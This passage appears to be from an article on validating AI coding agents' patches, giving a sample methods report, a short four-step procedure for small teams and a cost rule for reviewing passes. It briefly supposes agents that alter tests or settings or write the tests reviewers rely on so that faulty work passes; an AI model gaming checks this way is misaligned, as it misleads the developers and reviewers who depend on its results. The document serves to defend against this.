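> The agent could read the visible tests but could not change the copies used for scoring, and it had no access to the held-out tests. Reviewers recorded a first verdict before seeing the test results or the agent's report. After the validation began, the owner, who had not seen any results, corrected one held-out test that contradicted criterion 12 and then rescored all submissions. The panel's first two reviewers disagreed on 21 of 150 submissions, and a third reviewer decided those. All 400 assigned tasks are in the denominator. The estimated acceptance rate is 62.5 per cent (95 per cent interval 57.5 to 67.5, for these submissions only).

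This tells a reader much more than "independently validated", which is as vague as "double blind".

Reporting checklists improve reports more reliably than they improve the underlying work. In a Cochrane review that Hopewell and colleagues cite, reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, but better journals may have been more likely to endorse it. The COMPare project found undeclared outcomes in endorsing journals too. Nobody has yet tested whether following the AI guidelines leads to better studies, a limitation noted in the guidelines.

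### A short version for a small team

A team of two or three people can do the following.

1. Before the agent starts, write the acceptance criteria and a few held-out tests, and store them where the agent can't reach them.
2. When the agent finishes, apply its patch to a clean copy of the project and run the original tests and the held-out ones there.
3. Ask a colleague who did not instruct the agent to read the changes to tests and settings first, then the code, and only then the agent's summary.
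4. Record how many tasks the agent received and how many passed, who could change the tests, what changed after the start, and who settled any disagreement.

The AI guidelines express caution about using only part of their framework, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For instance, blinding reviewers helps little if the agent wrote the tests they rely on. The four steps therefore keep some protection at each stage, but they give a much less precise result. If the colleague checks 20 randomly chosen passes and finds nothing wrong, the true share of faulty passes could still be as high as 14 per cent.

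The full procedure makes most sense when a company is choosing between agents or deciding whether to use one for thousands of tasks. At £30 a review, the panel in the invented example would cost £4,500, excluding the cost of writing held-out tests. An acceptance rate of 62.5 per cent is little help with a single patch, since the developer needs to know whether that patch works.

The same figures give a rough rule for when to review individual passes. If about 20 per cent of passes are faulty, finding each faulty pass costs £150 in reviews. If it would cost less than that to discover and repair a faulty pass later, reviewing every pass costs more than it saves. For a one-off script whose output the user will check anyway, running the original tests in a clean copy is usually enough.
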